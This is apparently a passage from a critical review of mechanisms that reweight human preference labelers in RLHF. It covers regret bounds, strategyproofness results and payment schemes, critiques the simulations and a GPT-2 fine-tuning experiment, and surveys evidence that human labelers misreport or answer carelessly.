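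Freeman and colleagues avoid this by turning the weights into shares before mixing in a small chance of picking any labeler. Their method's regret is of order $T^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$ when it hears one labeler. Komiyama and colleagues randomly reserve a fraction of slots for exploration, about 17% with 5 labelers and 1,000 slots. The system picks a labeler uniformly in those slots and runs its lotteries only there.

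| Rule | Payoff | Regret, all heard | Regret, one heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Duan | Raw weight, all slots | $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ | $\sqrt T$ stated, but can be linear |
| Freeman and colleagues | Share, next slot | $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ | $T^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$ |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Share, any later slots | $\sqrt{TN}\log T$ | $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$ |

When labelers are not strategic, the best possible regret from consulting one labeler per slot is $\sqrt{TN}$. Komiyama and colleagues believe that truthful mechanisms cannot improve on $T^{2/3}$, but they also found that consulting just one extra labeler per slot, chosen at random, brings the regret back to $\sqrt{TN}\log T$.

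### Wanting a particular result

The labelers in Hao and Duan's introduction want to pull the result toward their own view. Suppose two labelers have equal weights. The first has a belief of 0.8 and wants the aggregate to be 0.8, while the second reports 0.4. If the first labeler honestly reports 0.8, the aggregate is 0.6. Reporting 1 instead raises it to 0.7 and reduces the first labeler's expected next raw weight by only about 0.5% at α = 0.12. A labeler who cares about the result would probably accept that reduction.

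Reweighting can even make such lies more effective. A labeler who has built up 90% of the weight through years of honest reports could get an aggregate of exactly 0.8 by reporting 0.84, and would lose nothing by doing so in the last slot.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers of this kind in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of $k$ labelers compares $n$ fixed pairs of responses and cares only about how well the final model serves their own tastes. The developer wants to maximise social welfare, defined as the labelers' average satisfaction. A labeler may answer as though they had different tastes, and a method is strategyproof if doing so never helps them, whatever the other labelers do.

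Hao and Duan show that one strategic labeler can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method. In their construction, the labeler disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains far more influence over the model by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

Strategyproofness can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can produce a model with only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with many options must either follow one fixed voter (a dictatorship) or choose between two options fixed in advance. The second kind of rule gives a poor outcome when everyone dislikes both options.

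To see why dictatorship does badly, suppose each of five labelers has a favourite style worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and all five value a compromise at 0.99. A dictator, even one chosen at random, would pick their own favourite, so average satisfaction would be 0.2, compared with 0.99 for the compromise.

This does not contradict Hao and Duan's theorem, because their labelers gain nothing from what the final model does. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same comparison and argue that real labelers do care about the model's behavior. That is plausible for activists or companies with a product to promote, but less so for someone paid by the hour to compare summaries.

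Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by restricting the problem and accepting approximate truthfulness. Their algorithm estimates how much each labeler values each feature of a response, such as length or formality, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median across labelers for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values within the margins.

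Moulin showed that using the median discourages exaggeration along a single scale, but this setting has many scales. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the model can vary each feature independently, which would be false if, for example, formal answers were always longer. They also assume that a labeler's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features.

Under these conditions, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, provided that the labeler's comparisons cover the full range of possible models. Up to logarithmic factors and a similar measure of coverage, the loss of welfare is at most of order

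$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$$

The first term falls as the number of labelers grows, but the second rises. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The first term also relies on the median being close to the mean, a reasonable assumption if tastes are spread evenly around the middle. If 60% of people value a feature at 0.1 and 40% value it at −1, the median is 0.1 but the mean is −0.34, so the algorithm would add a feature that lowers welfare.

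### Paying for honesty

Payments are another way to handle people who care about the result. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which groups submit reward models describing their preferences, with payments set so that honest submissions are optimal. Many such schemes extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which participants pay for the harm their participation causes others.

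Suppose one group says model A is worth 5 more to it than model B, while the other groups together value B at 3 more than A. The developer chooses A and charges the first group 3. If A were really worth only 2 more to that group, it would have paid 3 to gain 2 by exaggerating.

Hao and Duan object that payments require complicated billing, and the 2026 version adds that paying mobile users for each query would be costly. They also point out that existing payment schemes mostly cover a single round of feedback. The billing objection is weaker than it looks, because the platform still needs a billing system if weight determines pay. Otherwise, labelers need some other reason to want weight.

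A stronger objection is that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges the people who give feedback. That could work for companies that jointly commission a model, but hired labelers expect to be paid. When right answers are available, as Hao and Duan assume, a platform could pay labelers more the lower their squared loss. Without any reweighting, this would make honesty optimal for labelers who want only money, but those with a large enough stake in the result would still lie.

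### Speaking for a minority

Reweighting also affects labelers who sincerely report what they like and aren't trying to gain anything. Suppose 60% of customers prefer a formal style to a casual one, and the system records one random customer's choice for each prompt. A labeler who always reports 1 for formal has an expected squared loss of 0.4, and one who always reports 0 has 0.6. At α = 0.12, the first keeps about 95.2% of their raw weight per slot and the second about 92.8%. After 100 slots, the second labeler has $(0.928/0.952)^{100}$, or about 8%, of the first one's weight.

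If the labelers mirror the customers, with 60 who like formal and 40 who like casual, the aggregate starts at 0.6, the share of customers who prefer formal. After 100 slots, the 40 who like casual have about 5% of the total weight, and the aggregate is about 0.95. The labels have become less representative and also less accurate, since the expected squared loss is 0.24 at an aggregate of 0.6 and about 0.36 at 0.95. The regret guarantee allows this because it compares the system with the best single labeler, whose expected loss is 0.4.

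Labelers who want raw weight would instead all report 0.6, their forecast of the customers' choices. The aggregate would stay accurate, and no labeler would lose weight relative to the others.

Whether a developer should aim for accuracy or social welfare depends on the question. If a driver wants to know whether a road is congested, giving equal weight to a labeler who is usually wrong helps nobody, including that labeler. Accuracy is also easier to reward here, because road sensors eventually show who was right.

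For matters of taste, an accurate forecast of what most people choose can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose each person in the 60% gains 1 from formal answers and each person in the 40% loses 3. Average satisfaction is then 0.6 lower with formal answers than with casual ones, even though most people prefer formal answers. A developer who wants to maximise welfare therefore needs to know how strongly people feel. But no later observation can show whether someone who claims to lose 3 loses only 1, so the developer again faces the exaggeration problem that Kleine Buening and colleagues study.

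## Simulations, fine-tuning experiments and evidence of misreporting

Hao and Duan's tests all use questions with a recorded right answer, and the labelers are either simulated or radio sensors. The evidence that real people misreport comes from other researchers' studies of weather forecasts and online surveys.

### The 2024 simulation

The prompts in Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation are Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, a standard collection for training summarizers. The language model writes two summaries of each post. Hao and Duan then generate the labelers' beliefs and the right answers at random, so the quality of the summaries has no effect on the results.

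One figure plots the raw weights of 5 labelers over 100 slots, with 50 prompts in each. The most accurate labeler keeps the most weight and the least accurate keeps the least. The other figure, with 100 labelers, shows that average regret falls toward zero under the mechanism as the number of slots grows, but stays above zero under plain averaging and the median. Neither figure reports the quality of the tuned model, so the simulation doesn't show whether better labels led to better summaries.

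Hao and Duan also do not explain how the beliefs in their set-up are related to the answers. If the beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of the answers, the average of 100 beliefs would be close to 0.5, with a squared loss of about 0.25, while even the best labeler would have an average loss of about 0.32 over 100 slots. Plain averaging would then have negative regret, the opposite of what the figure shows, so they must have tied the beliefs to the answers somehow.

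### Synthetic labelers in the 2026 version

In the 2026 version, the first of five labelers always has a belief within 0.1 of the right answer. The second is off by about 0.5, which makes that labeler's reports useless, and the other three are off by about 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so they usually favour the wrong response. Each slot has 20 prompts. The best labeler's weight share passes 0.9 within 500 slots when the system receives reports from all five, and gets close to 0.8 within 2,500 slots when it receives them from one labeler at a time.

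This is about as easy as the task can be, since only one labeler knows anything. Even so, under the update rule the best labeler needs about 190 slots to reach a share of 90%, or more than three and a half years of weekly updates. If the best labeler had an expected loss of 0.20 and the other four had 0.22, the best labeler would have a share of only about 30% after 500 slots. That would do little harm, because the others would be nearly as good.

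The almost perfect labeler also hides the one-labeler rule's drift toward random selection.

Hao and Duan also compare their rule with expectation-maximisation (EM), Hedge and the median, using 50 labelers. They report that average regret falls toward zero only under their own rule. The result for Hedge is hard to reconcile with the theory. Hedge rewards exaggeration, but the reward is very small with 20 independent prompts per slot. At the step size for 500 slots, a labeler with belief 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.8004. Labelers who followed their incentives would therefore be almost honest, and Hedge should do about as well as the linear rule. Hao and Duan do not explain how they generated the misreports. The gap in their figure must come from something other than best responses to Hedge, perhaps from misreports much larger than those that maximise a labeler's payoff.

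### Teaching GPT-2 to recognise a busy channel

The 2026 version also includes an experiment that fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to identify whether a radio channel is busy. Earlier researchers recorded the data, which cover about 500,000 transmissions over four channels, with five radios. The dataset includes several sensors' estimates of the probability that a channel is busy. These estimates vary in noise and bias, and they serve as the labelers' beliefs.

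In each of 20 slots, the system aggregates the reports on 20,000 items, fine-tunes the model on them with DPO and tests it on another 5,000 items. The model is the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Training changes only small added components, which have about 0.3 million parameters. The model's answer comes from comparing the probabilities it gives to the words BUSY and IDLE.

Besides EM, Hedge and the median, Hao and Duan compare their rule with a weighted-majority scheme that Liu and Etesami presented at NeurIPS in 2025 and a Bayesian method that estimates each labeler's accuracy. When the system gets feedback from one labeler per slot, they replace Hedge with EXP3, a version of Hedge for that setting. Hao and Duan's rule has the highest win-rate at every model size. The median comes second, although it uses three labelers per slot in the one-labeler test. With 15 or 25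 labelers, the rule's win-rate drops slightly but stays above the median's.

The win-rate is an odd measure. In research on language models, it usually means the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, so every loss lowers it. Hao and Duan instead count the test items that the tuned model gets right and the untuned model gets wrong. They do not subtract the items that the untuned model gets right and the tuned model gets wrong. Suppose the untuned model is right on 60 items out of 100:

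| Tuned model | Errors fixed | New errors | Accuracy | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes some errors, adds none | 20 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Fixes more, adds many | 30 | 25 | 65% | 30% |
| Reverses every answer | 40 | 60 | 40% | 40% |

The least accurate model has the highest win-rate. Nothing suggests that Hao and Duan's model reverses answers, but the ranking by accuracy could differ from the one they report. They also write that training with EM or Hedge made GPT-2 worse. The win-rate cannot show this, because it ignores new errors and is never negative. Reporting accuracy on the same 5,000 items would settle both questions.

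Hao and Duan attribute Hedge's poor result to dishonest labelers, but the incentive to misreport is again too weak to explain it. At the step size for 20 slots and 5 labelers, a labeler with belief 0.8 would do best by reporting about 0.83, even if all 20,000 answers in a slot were the same, and that report still favours the same answer as an honest one would.

The most important missing comparison is plain averaging. With only twenty slots, the rule has little time to pick out the best labeler. If the best labeler had an expected loss of 0.05 and four others had 0.25, its share in the last slot would be about 42%, so the aggregate would still be largely a mixture and a plain average might do nearly as well. Hao and Duan also leave out a comparison with Freeman and colleagues' rule.

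These tests show that the rule can find an accurate source when the system can check the answers. They provide no evidence about how people respond to the incentive, because no human labelers took part and the experimenters decided whether each simulated labeler was honest.

### The wet bias

Hao and Duan's first piece of evidence that people misreport is the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008) measured this bias in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* by comparing about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places in the United States with actual rainfall. When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

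Bickel and Kim found that human forecasters introduced the bias in low forecasts, but they think the editing software may be responsible, rather than the public's dislike of surprise rain or the forecasters' desire for influence. Forecasters could change the probability only by changing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", after which an algorithm adjusted the numbers to match. The algorithm seemed to treat all probabilities that counted as dry, up to 29%, as nearly equivalent.

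Forecasts can also lean toward rain without anyone's help. Forecasters rarely edited the eight-day forecasts, yet these were too high by 5.2 percentage points on average, the same as the same-day ones. (The seven-day forecasts were 1.5 points too low.)

The desire for influence also fits poorly because a forecaster who believed 5.5% and reported 20% would lose weight under both Hedge and the linear rule. Under Hedge, the forecaster would gain weight by reporting slightly less than 5.5%. The Weather Channel was publishing its own forecasts, and the study involves no platform that weights forecasters by their record.

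The average bias later shrank. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) examined about 4.5 million of the channel's forecasts from 2008 to 2010 and found that they averaged about one percentage point too low across all lead times. However, the follow-up left out same-day forecasts, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

### Lying for pay

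The 2026 version adds better evidence, from Mechanical Turk. In four studies there, *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) found that a substantial number of participants misrepresented details such as their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify for a study. Most people answered the screening questions honestly, but in a study of a rare group, even a small share of liars can outnumber the group's real members. Suppose 20 people out of 1,000 own some product and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to. Then 49 of the 69 people who qualify don't own it.

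Wessling, Huber and Netzer report that one of them advertised a study for people who had written more than 10 reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 workers began it, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who dropped out may have been genuine reviewers who didn't want the bother.

These cases show that some paid workers lie when a false answer earns money and nobody checks it, which gives some support to Hao and Duan's assumption that labelers would misreport for payment. But these workers lied about themselves to get into a study. The cases don't show whether they would also lie about which response is better, especially when the platform later checks their answers.

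*The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020), which Hao and Duan also cite, points to earlier research in which workers screened by reputation tended to provide good data. This is encouraging for a rule based on past accuracy, though screening may work by selecting careful people without making anyone more honest.

### Strategy or carelessness?

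The clearest evidence of strategic behaviour in AI training comes from *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In five experiments, people changed their decisions to teach an AI system the behaviour they wanted. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU's news report *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

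These participants cared about what the AI would learn, not about their own weight, so the experiments are better evidence for the worry that opens the 2024 paper than for its theorem. The changes also may not have been calculated. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes deliberate attempts at personal gain from intuitive responses to social norms.

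There is little direct evidence that hired preference labelers lie to gain influence, and recent studies of labeling mostly document other problems. Surveys on Mechanical Turk suggest that carelessness is more common than lying. Kay (2025) cites estimates that 74% to 97% of Mechanical Turk respondents are careless, while about 40% admit to lying in surveys. The carelessness estimates are so high that they probably depend heavily on how carelessness is defined, and Kay points readers to a paper that qualifies them.

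Inconsistent answers can change the training data considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was systematic, so collecting more labels would not average it out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the labelers' answers reflect no real opinion.

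In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), labelers failed to notice that the experimenters had swapped their stated preferences. What labelers believe about the system can influence their preferences, even when they are honest and attentive. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 people compared videos of a self-driving car. Changing what they believed about the car's abilities significantly changed their preferences, even after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

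Hao and Duan's rule would reduce the influence of careless labelers as well as dishonest ones, if the system can check the answers. If a labeler's reports scatter randomly around their belief with a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected squared loss rises by 0.04, the same as it would with a deliberate lie of 0.2 on every prompt.

Labelers' motives matter more for the truthfulness theorem, which assumes that labelers have a definite belief and choose the report that maximises their payoff. The theorem also leaves out the effort of forming a belief. At α = 0.12, removing all that random scatter would save a labeler only about 0.5% of their raw weight per slot, which may not be worth the extra care.

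To test whether the incentive works, researchers could ask two groups of people the same checkable questions, pay one group by raw weight and the other a flat fee, and compare their accuracy. Testing whether exact truthfulness has any practical advantage over Hedge would be much harder, because the two rules call for almost identical reports and few people state probabilities that precisely.
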